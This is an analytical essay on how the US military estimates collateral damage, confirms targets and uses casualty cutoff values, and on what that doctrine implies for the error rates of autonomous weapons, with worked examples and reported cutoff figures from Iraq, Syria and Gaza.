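# Collateral damage estimation and the errors an autonomous weapon may be allowed to make

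## How a strike is approved, and what an autonomous weapon would take over

The US military uses collateral damage estimation (CDE) to estimate, before an attack, how much harm a weapon will do to civilians and civilian property near the target. CDE is part of a longer procedure in which staff officers, intelligence analysts, lawyers and commanders decide what to attack and which weapon to use. The procedure also requires positive identification (PID), which means reasonable certainty that the object of attack is a legitimate military target. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and engages targets without further human action, so either the weapon would have to meet these requirements itself or the people who send it out would have to meet them in advance.

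The procedure is based on three duties in the law of war. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, and every feasible step to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to them. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Principles and rules of international humanitarian law* (2020) describes the first two duties as absolute, while the word "feasible" limits the third. *Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) classes the duty of precaution as customary law, which applies in civil wars as well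 as wars between states.

Rules of engagement are orders that state when, against whom and on whose authority troops may use force in a particular operation. They can forbid an attack that the law would allow.

### From nomination to assessment

Suppose analysts believe that a warehouse on the edge of a town holds rockets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a US manual of targeting doctrine, sets out what should happen next.

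One of the components under the joint force commander (the air, land, naval or special operations forces) nominates the warehouse. Analysts open an electronic folder on it, recording what the building is, exactly where it stands and what it does for the enemy. Intelligence agencies may then vet the folder, checking the building's function and flagging doubts. The Joint Staff's slide briefing *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009) describes the agencies voting and giving advice on each target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff treat vetting as optional in the 2018 manual, on the grounds that vetting every target strains the agencies and draws effort away from targets with a high risk of mischaracterization. The agencies' answers do not bind the commander.

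A validation board checks the nomination against the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement. If the warehouse passes, it goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if, for example, certain weapons may not be used there. Hospitals, schools and embassies are on the no-strike list, a database of places that forces may not attack unless those places lose their protection.

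Then come the weapon and the damage. Specialists match a bomb and fuze to the building, and trained, certified staff estimate the collateral damage, in up to five levels of increasing detail. The Joint Staff boil the method down to five questions:

1. Can the attacker positively identify the object?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or serious environmental hazards within the weapon's reach?
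3. Would a different weapon or method of attack spare them and still do the job?
4. If not, how many civilians will the attack probably kill or injure?
5. Is that excessive against the expected advantage, and do the rules of engagement send the decision to a higher commander?

A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises throughout on the law and the rules of engagement, but the joint force commander decides, by approving a prioritized list of targets. If the expected collateral damage exceeds criteria set for the theater, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The estimate is only one part of the decision, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out authorizing a strike "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process".

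The order reaches a unit, in this case an aircrew. The crew plans the mission, confirms that the warehouse still matches the folder and releases the weapon. If it becomes apparent before release that the warehouse is no longer a lawful target, the crew or its commanders must cancel or suspend the attack. After the strike, analysts assess the damage to the target, the bomb's performance and the collateral damage, and they may recommend a second strike.

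### When there are only minutes

The warehouse is an example of deliberate targeting, which deals with things that planners already know about. Dynamic targeting deals with what turns up during current operations, usually within the current 24 hours, such as a launcher pulling out of a shed or an enemy commander getting into a car. It has six steps, which the military calls find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A sensor picks up something of interest. Analysts or aircrew establish where and what it is in the "fix" step, which includes PID. Someone keeps the object in view while staff validate it, choose a weapon, estimate the collateral damage and obtain a decision. The crew attacks and looks at the result. If they lose sight of the object before the attack, they will probably have to fix it again.

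The number of people involved in approving a strike varies widely. In a Joint Staff flow chart for strikes in Afghanistan in 2009, targeting cells at the headquarters in the country, the air operations center and US Central Command work together on the damage estimate, and a commander then hears a briefing and approves or refuses the strike. At the other extreme, a single aircraft with its own sensors and missiles can go from finding a target to engaging it through what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

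The Joint Chiefs hold both kinds of strike to the same general standards of intelligence, but they accept that analysts may have less detail about a dynamic target at the time of attack. For the most urgent targets, the joint force commander may also accept a higher risk, including to civilians. Outsiders can't easily establish how much detail a crew may go without, because the manual on the subject, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution.

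### Foreseen harm and mistaken harm

A baker works across the road from the warehouse, and the estimators expect that the blast may kill him. The commander has them look for a smaller bomb, but none will do. He then weighs the baker's death against the value of destroying the rockets and approves the strike. The strike kills the baker. His death is foreseen harm, meaning that someone expected, counted and accepted it. Such harm may be lawful, "albeit regrettable" in the ICRC's words, if the attacker took all feasible precautions.

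Now suppose that the warehouse held flour, and that the men carrying sacks were the baker's suppliers. Nobody weighed their deaths, because the analysts had taken them for fighters. This is misidentification, an attack on a person or object wrongly taken for a military target. Or suppose that the rockets were real, but the strike also killed undetected civilians, a family sleeping behind the building whom no sensor had picked up. Both cases are mistaken harm, meaning that people died because of an error about who or what was there.

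The law judges expected civilian harm and targeting mistakes by different rules. Proportionality covers only harm that the attacker could expect, so it doesn't count a death that no careful attacker would have expected. The remaining legal question about such a death is whether the attacker took the feasible precautions. In its 2024 report on challenges to the law of war, the ICRC discusses targeting mistakes as a matter of carelessness, separately from its complaint that some states stretch proportionality to make civilian deaths more acceptable.

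The arithmetic differs as well. Let *B* be the number of bystanders whom the estimators expect the strike to kill, *T* the number of people who would die at the target itself, and *p* the probability that the identification is wrong. If the identification is wrong, the people at the target are civilians too. Leaving undetected civilians aside,

expected civilian deaths = *B* + *pT*.

CDE estimates *B*. PID is pass or fail, and once a target has passed, the calculation goes ahead as though *p* were zero. In an invented example where *B* is 1, *T* is 20 and *p* is 5 percent, the missing term also comes to one death, the same as the figure the commander saw. Undetected civilians would add to this. The Joint Staff says the method does not account for "unknown transient" noncombatants, weapon malfunction, operational delivery errors or altered tactics.

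### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a human who decides. In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told commanders to automate the steps of targeting where possible, but warned them against relying on automation for targeting expertise.

The Pentagon's main system of this kind is Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. The most detailed public account of it is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Maven combines drone video, satellite imagery, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around a possible target, and human analysts are responsible for validating the labels. The software then ranks the aircraft and other weapons within reach, using constraints such as time to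 strike, distance and fuel. A person picks one and orders the strike. Large language models also let users ask the system questions in ordinary English and get suggested courses of action.

US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes Pentagon officials who put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days and the number of users at over 100,000, up from about 50,000 in January. The strikes averaged roughly one target every four minutes, but many teams work in parallel, so this average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a single target. CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigor. It offers evidence about speed and staffing, notably a series of exercises in which about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000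 from the Iraq war, but this evidence doesn't measure how often the targets were the right ones.

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", including weapons that an operator supervises and can override. By this definition, autonomous weapons existed before the debate about them. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that it covers missile interceptors, anti-radiation missiles (which home in on radars) and even landmines. A UN expert group agreed in 2026 on wording for lethal autonomous weapons, which adds that the system identifies the target and engages it in a way that results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood find that too broad as well, because falling debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people. They also object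 that a regulation on weapons that "can" select targets would not, on a strict reading, cover one that is malfunctioning. They admit this may look like a quibble, but it matters more than their other objections for a discussion of error.

The table compares both kinds of system at each step of a strike. The last column follows from the definition and assumes a weapon that searches an area for a class of target, such as rocket launchers.

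| Step | Who does it in an ordinary strike | With Maven | With an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominate and vet | Component staffs, intelligence agencies | Software flags candidates, people confirm them | People choose a class of target and an area |
| Validate | Validation board | People, with the data on one screen | People, for the class only |
| Estimate collateral damage | Certified estimators | People, with population data on the same map | People, for the area as a whole |
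| Advise and approve | Military lawyer, then commander | People, with a ranked list of weapons | People, before activation |
| Identify the object on the spot | Aircrew and analysts | Software labels, a person confirms | The weapon |
| Release | Aircrew | A person gives the order | The weapon |
| Cancel if something is wrong | Aircrew or commander | A person | The weapon, or a supervising operator if there is one |
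| Assess afterwards | Analysts | People, using live sensor feeds | People |

Maven helps with nearly every step in the table but completes none of them. The autonomous weapon takes over only three, but during those three a crew could still have noticed that the warehouse held flour. The steps left to people also change. The commander approves strikes on a type of object within a given area and period, rather than on one building. The lawyer advises before anyone knows what the weapon will find. The estimators have no fixed aimpoint from which to measure the danger to the baker, so they can at best estimate an average or a worst case for the area.

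The two kinds of system differ only in whether a human confirms the target, and the definitions do not specify how carefully the human must do so. If a user approves every yellow box within seconds, the system still counts as decision support, but it will misidentify targets about as often as the software would alone.

With an autonomous weapon, nobody confirms the individual target, so someone has to decide beforehand how often the weapon may be wrong. One way is to set an error budget, which is a total tolerated rate of wrongful harm divided among the stages that can cause it. A parcel company might tolerate ten lost parcels in every 10,000, and allot three to the sorting hall, two to the vans and five to the doorstep. If the sorting hall starts losing six, the vans and the doorstep together have to lose three fewer, or the company exceeds its total. For a weapon, the stages would be the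 intelligence behind the choice of target class and area, the identification by its sensors, the search for bystanders and the flight of the munition. Each share is useful only if someone can measure the errors at that stage. Customers tell the parcel company when a parcel is lost, but an air force won't learn that a warehouse it struck held flour unless someone investigates afterwards.

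## How collateral damage estimation works and what its percentages measure

The US military sets out its method for estimating harm to bystanders in Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Instruction (CJCSI) 3160.01. The public can read two editions, both titled *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*. The 2009 edition merged an older manual on damage estimates with a separate policy on no-strike lists. The 2015 edition is the second revision of that text and incorporates lessons from Iraq, Afghanistan, Libya and the campaign against Islamic State.

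The later editions are not public. Edition C was already in use around January 2021, when Defense Daily, a trade newspaper, described it as classified. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026), for a five-day course open only to students with a secret clearance, refers to Edition E, dated 31 July 2024. Edition D presumably came between them. The course still covers five levels of analysis and a casualty worksheet, so the outline of the method is probably unchanged, though the percentages may have changed. Schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands use the same courseware, so the method is taught well beyond US forces.

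The public editions lack the most useful numbers. The danger distances for each weapon are in password-protected tables on the military's secret network, and the table of population densities is blank in both editions. An outsider can follow the procedure but can't check the real danger distances, so every distance and density in the examples below is invented.

### Five questions and five levels

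The five basic questions cover, in order, identification, bystanders, gentler weapons, likely casualties, and whether the harm is excessive and who must decide. Level 1 addresses the first two. Levels 2, 3 and 4 address the third by looking for a weapon, or a way of using it, that keeps bystanders out of danger. Level 5 produces the casualty figure and determines whether the decision goes to a higher commander. No level determines whether the harm would be excessive. The Joint Chiefs of Staff omit that half of the fifth question when they restate it at Level 5, and the judgement stays with the commander.

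The Joint Chiefs also reworded the first question. In 2009 the estimator asked, "Can I PID [positively identify] the object I want to affect?" In 2015 they changed the question to whether PID had been established, because they no longer wanted identification to be primarily the estimator's job. The estimator now confirms that someone else has identified the object, and stops if no one has.

At each of the first four levels, analysts take a collateral effects radius (CER) from the tables and measure it outward from the aimpoint or from the outline of the target. They search the area inside, called the collateral hazard area, for homes, schools, parks and anything else civilian. If they find nothing, the result is "low" and the method allows the strike under that level's restrictions. Otherwise the result is "high" and they move to the next level, where a tighter restriction on the weapon usually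 makes the radius smaller.

| Level | What analysts test | What a "low" result allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial analysis | One radius that covers almost every conventional US weapon | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2. General analysis | The largest radius among precision-guided weapons | Precision-guided weapons only |
| 3. Weaponeering analysis | The radius of a particular warhead and fuze | That warhead, or for guided weapons one with a smaller radius, sometimes with a delay fuze |
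| 4. Refined analysis | The distance at which blast damages the type of building nearby | A named warhead, usually set to explode underground or inside the target |
| 5. Casualty analysis | The estimated number of civilian casualties | The weapon already analysed, at times when the estimate does not exceed the cutoff value |

The Joint Chiefs call Level 1 the most important and complex step. Analysts must draw the first hazard area and check that the rules of engagement permit the attack and that the target has no civilian function. They also look for anything nearby that could release poison, floodwater or uncontrollable fire. If the warehouse from the previous section also supplied a town's shops, it would be a dual-use target and need a Level 5 estimate regardless of what stood around it. If it held pesticide, a specialist agency would model the plume and add its casualties to the total.

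Much of this work depends on overhead imagery, and the two editions treat old imagery differently. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff barred imagery more than 90 days old, with a waiver to 180 days if nothing suggested that the area had changed. In 2015 they removed that limit. An analyst without imagery less than 90 days old may still produce an estimate but must tell the commander about the additional risk. Because a family can move into an empty house in an afternoon, even imagery that met the 90-day limit could be out of date.

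At Level 2, analysts keep the choice of weapon wide so aircrew can use whatever guided bomb they have on board. They can draw the hazard area around the whole target, which is quick, or around each aimpoint, which takes longer but clears more strikes. They skip this level for unguided bombs and artillery. At Level 3, analysts may add a delay fuze, which lets the bomb bury itself before it explodes. The ground then absorbs most of the fragments, and the main danger comes from the earth and stones thrown out of the crater.

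Level 4 is meant to protect people inside buildings. If there is a park or a market within the Level 3 hazard area, the estimate therefore goes on to Level 5, even if the houses would pass at Level 4. For the houses, analysts look up a radius for each type of wall, or use an average if they can't tell what a wall is made of. The 2009 edition also required a set direction of attack at Level 4 for bombs dropped from aircraft, since fragments fly mostly forward. The 2015 edition makes this optional for guided bombs.

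Every added restriction has a drawback for the attacker. A bomb that explodes underground may fail to destroy the target, and a required heading may take an aircraft over enemy guns. The Joint Chiefs present the levels as a way to trade such risks against the risk to civilians. They describe the risk at "low" as varying by level. Level 1 low carries the lowest probability of collateral damage, while Level 4 low with a guided bomb carries a "slightly elevated" risk. At Level 5, low means that expected casualties do not exceed the cutoff value for the operation, so a strike with five expected civilian casualties would be low if the cutoff were five.

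### What the 10 percent and the 1 percent refer to

At Levels 1 to 3, the radius is the distance beyond which an exposed person has less than a 10 percent probability of a serious wound. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define that person as standing, unprotected, in a summer-weight uniform, on open rolling terrain. The 2009 wording was "serious/lethal wounds", and the 2015 wording is "serious wounds".

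The figure applies to one person at one distance, and the probability that the strike seriously wounds somebody can be far higher. Suppose ten people stand just outside the radius, each with an almost 10 percent chance of a serious wound. On average, nearly one of them will be seriously wounded. If the wounds are independent, the probability that at least one person is seriously wounded is about 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The analysts would still record a low estimate, because all ten are outside the hazard area.

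The real risk at the edge should be smaller than this, because the table-makers round each radius up and, for guided bombs, assume the least accurate guidance system that fits the warhead. Outsiders don't have the tables, so they can't tell how much smaller it is.

At Level 4 the threshold applies to buildings instead of people, and both public editions word it in two ways. One passage limits fractional structural damage to less than 1 percent, which describes how much of a building the blast may damage. Another limits the *probability* of fractional structural damage to less than 1 percent, which describes how often damage may occur. A building certain to lose half a percent of its structure would meet the first limit but not the second. The difference may matter little to analysts, who only read a distance from a table, but it matters to anyone who quotes the 1 percent as a standard.

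The Joint Chiefs use buildings as a stand-in for people because they assume that people indoors are killed or injured mainly when the building collapses on them. They acknowledged in the 2009 edition of their methodology that this reasoning has a gap, because nobody had characterized the effects of debris thrown by the blast, though operations had shown it to be a significant hazard to civilians. The same acknowledgment was still in the text in 2015.

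Both thresholds depend partly on how much risk a military accepts. *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), from France's joint doctrine centre (CICDE), leaves the accepted probability of injury or death to the French Defence Staff and gives 0.1, 1 and 10 percent as examples. For the same bomb, a lower percentage produces a larger radius and more "high" results. The US figure is meant for wartime, and the Joint Chiefs rule out using the method for live-fire training because it allows more risk than they would accept there.

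Both percentages describe what happens around an aimpoint after someone has chosen it, not how often the wrong target is chosen. If the warehouse holds flour instead of rockets, the radius, the percentages and the "low" label stay the same. The 10 percent threshold is therefore no precedent for an autonomous weapon that misidentifies one target in ten. The Joint Chiefs state in a note to the first question that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification, so by their account the percentages apply to the smaller part of the problem.

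### How two errors become one radius

A radius has to allow for the weapon landing off its mark. Two errors contribute to this. Delivery error is the scatter of weapons around the point they are aimed at, and the military expresses it as CE90, the radius of a circle in which 90 percent of them should land. Target location error arises because the coordinates themselves may be slightly off. Its measure, TLE90, is the distance within which the true position lies 90 percent of the time. The table-makers combine them as a root sum of squares:

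total error = √(CE90² + TLE90²)

If the delivery error is 6 metres, the location error is 8 metres, and the two are independent, the total error is the square root of 36 + 64, or 10 metres. Simple addition would give 14 metres, which is too high because independent errors are seldom both large in the same direction.

Suppose the warhead's effects reach 40 metres before the risk falls below the threshold, and the total error is 10 metres. The Joint Chiefs of Staff state only that a collateral effects radius (CER) combines the effects radius with the total error. On the simplest reading, the two are added, which gives a CER of 50 metres. A school 60 metres from the aimpoint is outside the hazard area. A house at 45 metres is inside it, so the result is high, even though the house is outside the effects radius of a bomb that hits the aimpoint exactly.

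The analysts can try to get the house outside the CER. A warhead with an effects radius of 35 metres would reduce the CER to 45 metres. The rule counts a distance equal to the CER as clear, so the result would be low. Moving the aimpoint 5 metres away from the house would also work, if the bomb would still destroy the target from there. Even if the school were on the opposite side, it would still be 55 metres away and outside the CER.

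The same numbers can be used to estimate how well the school is protected when the bomb works properly. One bomb in ten lands more than 10 metres off target. A bomb would have to miss by more than 20 metres to explode within 40 metres of the school. If misses follow a bell curve in each direction, only about one bomb in 10,000 misses by that much. But this estimate covers only ordinary scatter. Among other things, the method leaves out malfunctions such as a broken fin, which may cause a bomb to miss by much more.

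With a moving target, analysts must estimate how far it will be from the nearest civilian object when the weapon explodes. They cannot know this exactly in advance, because a truck keeps driving between clearance and impact. They must therefore allow for its speed, its possible turns and the weapon's time of flight, with what the Joint Chiefs call "an appropriate amount of conservatism". They may also draw the radius around each house along the likely route, rather than around the target, and attack only where the truck would be outside all the circles. Software could apply such circles as no-fire zones, so this part of the method would carry over fairly easily to an autonomous weapon, although it would protect only buildings that had been mapped.

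### A casualty estimate worked through

If the house can't be cleared, the analysts go to Level 5 and fill in a worksheet with one line for each civilian building or outdoor place that the weapon affects. The formula in the 2015 edition is

casualty estimate = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The total area is length times width times number of floors. Analysts estimate by eye, in steps of 5 percent, how much of it lies within the radius. The population density comes from a regional table that lists about 25 kinds of place, such as a village house, a hospital or a stadium, with separate figures for day, night and special events. The casualty factor, the fraction of people in the affected area who are likely to become casualties, is either 1.0 or 0.25. It is 1.0 for people outdoors and for people in a building that is at least partly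 in the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 for people in a building that only the outer half touches.

In this example, the house has two floors of 60 by 50 feet each, or 6,000 square feet in total. It starts 45 metres from the aimpoint, so about 30 percent of it lies within a 50-metre radius, all in the outer half of that radius. Half of a small park lies within the Level 3 radius, which analysts use for outdoor places.

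| | Affected area (sq ft) | People per 1,000 sq ft, day / night | Casualty factor | Estimate, day / night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 6,000 × 0.30 = 1,800 | 4 / 10 | 0.25 | 1.8 / 4.5 |
| Park | 8,000 × 0.50 = 4,000 | 1 / 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 / 0 |
| Total, rounded up | | | | 6 / 5 |

With a cutoff value of five, the casualty estimate would be too high for a daytime strike but not for a night strike. The analysts would record the target as Level 5 low and add the words "Night attack only". The estimate also includes any people the enemy is holding at the target as human shields, if the analysts know of them and can't find a way to spare them.

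These figures are less precise than their decimals make them look. The assumed density puts 60 people asleep in the house, and the worksheet gives an estimate of 4.5 casualties among them. If one corner of the building reached into the inner 25 metres, the casualty factor would rise to 1.0 and the estimate for the same affected area would be 18 casualties. A small error in measuring the distance could quadruple the estimate. The Joint Chiefs warn against ever presenting a Level 5 estimate as a precise casualty count.

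The total also counts the wounded as well as the dead, so it is not quite the number *B* in the previous section's formula, which counted only deaths.

Analysts include people at the target itself on the worksheet only if they have classed the target as dual-use. They then count everyone in the affected part of the building as a civilian, with a casualty factor of 1.0, unless intelligence supports something more specific. If they have classed the building as purely military, they leave the people inside out of the calculation, so the term *pT* drops out of the same formula.

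### What the method leaves out

In 2015 the Joint Chiefs of Staff continued to exclude malfunctions, delivery errors, altered tactics and unknown passers-by from collateral damage estimates. Analysts assume that the weapon, including its guidance system, works as designed. They should still look for predictable gatherings, such as a football match or rush-hour traffic.

Troops also need no estimate for most direct-fire weapons, such as tank guns, machine guns, and aircraft guns and rockets up to 105 mm. The method does not cover secondary explosions, in which the strike sets off ammunition or fuel at the target, because the Joint Chiefs consider the result too unpredictable to estimate.

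The exclusion of secondary explosions was new in 2015. If the target is a warehouse full of rockets, these explosions are probably the greatest danger to the baker across the road, and commanders have to judge that danger without a number. The published radii can also be too small, because the tables assume rolling ground and soft soil. The Joint Chiefs note that a bomb's collateral effects radius (CER) can be significantly larger on flat, open ground.

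Under time pressure, troops may use a shorter version called a field estimate. A member of the aircrew, a forward observer or the controller who directs aircraft from the ground typically makes it, and usually passes it on by voice. The Joint Chiefs describe this as a degraded mode that can increase risk. At least one person in the chain of approval must be a certified analyst, and Level 4 is normally off limits. Commanders may not use the method as the sole reason to delay fire on a lawful target, and it doesn't limit self-defence.

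These exclusions leave it unclear how to classify small armed drones. The Joint Chiefs exempt direct-fire weapons because the danger to bystanders comes from where the rounds fall, and the explosion of each round adds little. Their examples are guns and unguided rockets, and they don't mention small drones. A drone that fires a gun seems to fit the exemption, but one that dives into its target with a warhead is more like a guided bomb and so should need its own entry in the tables. The law of war, including distinction and proportionality, applies in either case, so an exemption removes only the duty to calculate a numerical estimate.

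Even a full estimate would show little about such a weapon. Suppose a small drone has an effects radius of 5 metres and a total error of 3 metres. Its CER is 8 metres, and its hazard area is about 200 square metres, against nearly 7,900 for the bomb in the earlier example. Few buildings lie within 8 metres of a vehicle on an open road, so almost every strike will be rated low. This is partly a real gain, because a small warhead endangers fewer people. The remaining danger is mainly that a strike will harm passers-by or hit the wrong person or vehicle, and the method counts neither. If an uncounted pedestrian were within reach in one strike out of 50, launching 1,000 such drones would endanger about 20 people while every estimate showed none.

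The assumption that the guidance system works as designed covers much more for an autonomous weapon than for a bomb. A bomb's guidance system steers to coordinates that people have chosen, and the tables allow for its usual inaccuracy. An autonomous weapon's sensors and software may also choose the target. If they mistake a school bus for a rocket launcher, the estimate does not account for the error, because it is either a failure of identification, which comes before the calculation, or a malfunction, which the calculation assumes will not happen. A commander could therefore receive a correctly calculated low estimate for a weapon that often picks the wrong vehicle.

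### Checking the estimates against outcomes

The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the method as conservative, and its individual parts support that description. The radii are based on weapons tests, combat observations and physical models, and a joint technical group accredits them. Rounding is always upward. The exclusions, however, lower the estimates. Finding out which effect is larger would require comparing estimates with the actual results of strikes.

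Larry Lewis, a researcher at the US research organization CNA, has pressed for this comparison for years. He helped write the Joint Staff's 2010 civilian casualty study, which recommended using real-world data to validate the estimates. *Civilian Casualties*, a follow-up he co-wrote in 2018, found that the formal process "has never been calibrated with real world data". Defense Daily reported on both studies around January 2021. Lewis told the newspaper that strikes on buildings kept causing casualties that nobody had anticipated when approving the strike, and he called the problem systematic. He said the comparison had not been made because nobody in the Pentagon had the job of championing such work or a budget for it.

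Lewis points out in the 2018 study that calibration could also reveal cases in which the method overestimates casualties, and that correcting these would give commanders more freedom to attack. The test ought therefore to appeal to the military as well as to the military's critics.

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told the newspaper by email that trained analysts carry out the method, and that it is neither an algorithm nor a computer program. The analysts may use software, notably a tool called DCiDE, but the software needs their input. This reply does not address Lewis's complaint, which was about accuracy, because a procedure carried out by people can also be inaccurate. When asked how well DCiDE helps to reduce civilian casualties, Lewis said that "we don't really have an answer", and the Pentagon had released no information on the question.

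The percentages in the training standards measure how well students apply the method. Under the 2009 edition, a student had to produce a casualty figure within 10 percent of the approved answer. The Joint Targeting School now requires at least 80 percent in both a practical and a written exam, with no retest for those who fail. Such exams can show that two analysts with the same pictures will reach about the same number, but not that the number is right. The military does adjust the method based on experience, and the 2015 revision drew on lessons from five operations, but such adjustments don't measure how far off the method is on average. If the military has made that measurement since 2021, the result isn't public.

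A proper test would require more than comparing estimated and actual casualties, because most strikes that end at Levels 1 to 4 carry no casualty estimate, only the word "low". Investigators would first have to measure how often strikes rated low harmed civilians, which means looking for casualties after strikes in which nobody expected any. They would also have to separate the deaths by cause. A death from blast beyond the published radius would be an error in the tables, while a death in a passing car would reflect the decision to leave passers-by out of the estimate. If the people in the warehouse were the baker's suppliers, they died because they were misidentified, and a more accurate radius would not have prevented their deaths.

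## Casualty cutoff values and who may approve expected civilian deaths

Once analysts have a Level 5 casualty estimate, someone with enough authority must accept it or call off the strike. Until 2018 the US military used a casualty cutoff value (NCV) to decide who had that authority. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined it in 2009 as a threshold for expected casualties. If an estimate exceeded it, the combatant commander (the officer who runs US operations in a region) had to forward the target to the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless the rules of engagement delegated that decision. The rules of engagement also contained the number, which could differ between operations.

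A cutoff value is easy to confuse with other kinds of number:

| Kind of number | Above it | At or below it |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff value | A higher authority decides | The usual commander decides |
| Legal limit | The attack is unlawful | The attack passes that legal test |
| Quota | No further harm is allowed | Harm is allowed without further weighing |
| Error tolerance | Too many attacks hit the wrong people, and use of the weapon stops | The military accepts the mistakes |

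The law of war sets no numerical limit on civilian deaths, and the Joint Chiefs state that nothing in their method limits or increases a commander's legal obligations. With a cutoff of five, a strike may therefore be unlawful even if only two casualties are expected, and one with eight expected casualties may be lawful if the right person approves it. Some critics call the use of a cutoff a war crime. Graham (2018) argues in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value* that this charge fails because it does not meet the state of mind requirement for a conviction under the International Criminal Court's statute. His argument concerns criminal guilt, so a cutoff could still be badly chosen even if using it is not a crime.

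A casualty cutoff is very different from an error tolerance, as a cutoff of zero shows. Analysts round every estimate up, so under a zero cutoff even a tenth of an expected casualty sends the decision to a higher authority. But the cutoff covers only expected casualties, so a strike on civilians mistaken for fighters could meet it with an estimate of zero.

### How the number began

Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force colonel, told Defense Daily in 2021 that the idea goes back to 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. A CIA drone had found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, leaving his house in Kandahar with four people. Gersten, who headed the drone operations cell, thought they were bodyguards. A lawyer at US Central Command in Florida objected that nobody could prove it. The general in charge held fire, and Omar drove away.

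Some months later, by Gersten's account, Central Command held a conference to set numbers in advance that commanders could use against lawyers and "other second guessers". As he describes it, a commander would reason, "NCV value of 6. There's 4. I'm in", meaning that the strike could go ahead because the four expected civilian deaths were below the cutoff of six.

The argument in Kandahar was about who the four people were. With a cutoff of six, the general could have fired without finding out, because even four civilian deaths would have been within the limit. If Gersten is right, commanders wanted the cutoff to serve as permission from the beginning, and the 2009 definition gives it a more modest role than its first users had in mind. His account of other people's motives calls for some caution, because he is one witness speaking twenty years later and he thinks the cutoff was a mistake.

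### Reported values in Iraq, Afghanistan, Syria and Gaza

Rules of engagement are usually secret, and the figures below come from former officials, journalists and campaign groups.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reportedly had to authorise every target with an estimate of more than thirty civilian casualties. A Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that the command had listed 24 to 28 targets with high casualty estimates. Officers briefed these targets up the chain of command to President Bush, and US forces struck twenty of them. Planners had begun with more than 11,000 aimpoints, dropped many, and found less harmful ways to attack many others.

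Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing* quotes Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon intelligence analyst, who said that up to 29 civilian deaths in a strike on Saddam Hussein were "not a problem", while thirty required going to Rumsfeld or Bush. The headline interprets this as meaning that killing Saddam was worth up to 29 civilian lives. Garlasco was describing who had to approve the strike, but his "not a problem" suggests that people inside the system understood the number in much the same way as the headline writer.

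A firm figure for Afghanistan is harder to find. Gersten's six is an illustration, and he gives no actual value for that war.

Gersten, a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, says the cutoff value there was zero for most targets until the US relaxed its rules at the end of 2016. The value also depended on who the target was. It was typically zero for a low-level commander, while Gersten gives 30 for Osama bin Laden. When he needed a higher value, say 15, he telephoned his superior or General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, sometimes in the middle of the night. "100 times out of 100", he recalls, Austin told him to do what he thought best.

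That record could mean that the trigger was useless, because the senior officer immediately handed the decision back. It could also mean that Gersten called only about strikes he was sure of. A count of the strikes nobody requested would settle the matter, but no public source provides one. Iraq in 2003 offers some contrast, since between four and eight of the listed targets were not attacked, whether or not anyone formally refused them. Planners had prepared that list months ahead, whereas Gersten was calling during an operation, and he says a proper discussion took hours.

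After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli military responded by letting mid-ranking officers order strikes in Gaza that put up to 20 civilians at risk. The New York Times reported this in December 2024, and Reuters summarised the report in The Nightly's *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*. According to Country News' *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*, the newspaper also found that the military had removed a daily limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger. On a few occasions the high command approved strikes it knew would put as many as 100 civilians at risk. From November 2023 the military tightened the rules and halved the number of civilians who could be put at risk in a strike on a low-level target.

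The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* reports that the Israeli military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed but maintained that its methods adhere to the law. According to The Jerusalem Post, a senior officer told the New York Times that the rules changed because the leadership believed Israel faced an existential threat.

The cutoff alone is a poor guide to how much harm a campaign will do. It matters more how often commanders come near the cutoff and for what kind of target. Israel's cutoff of 20 was lower than the American cutoff of 30 in 2003, but Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* counts 136 strikes in Gaza that each killed at least 15 people, while the American list had 24 to 28 targets. The comparison is rough, because the Gaza figure is based on recorded deaths and the American figure on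 estimates made beforehand.

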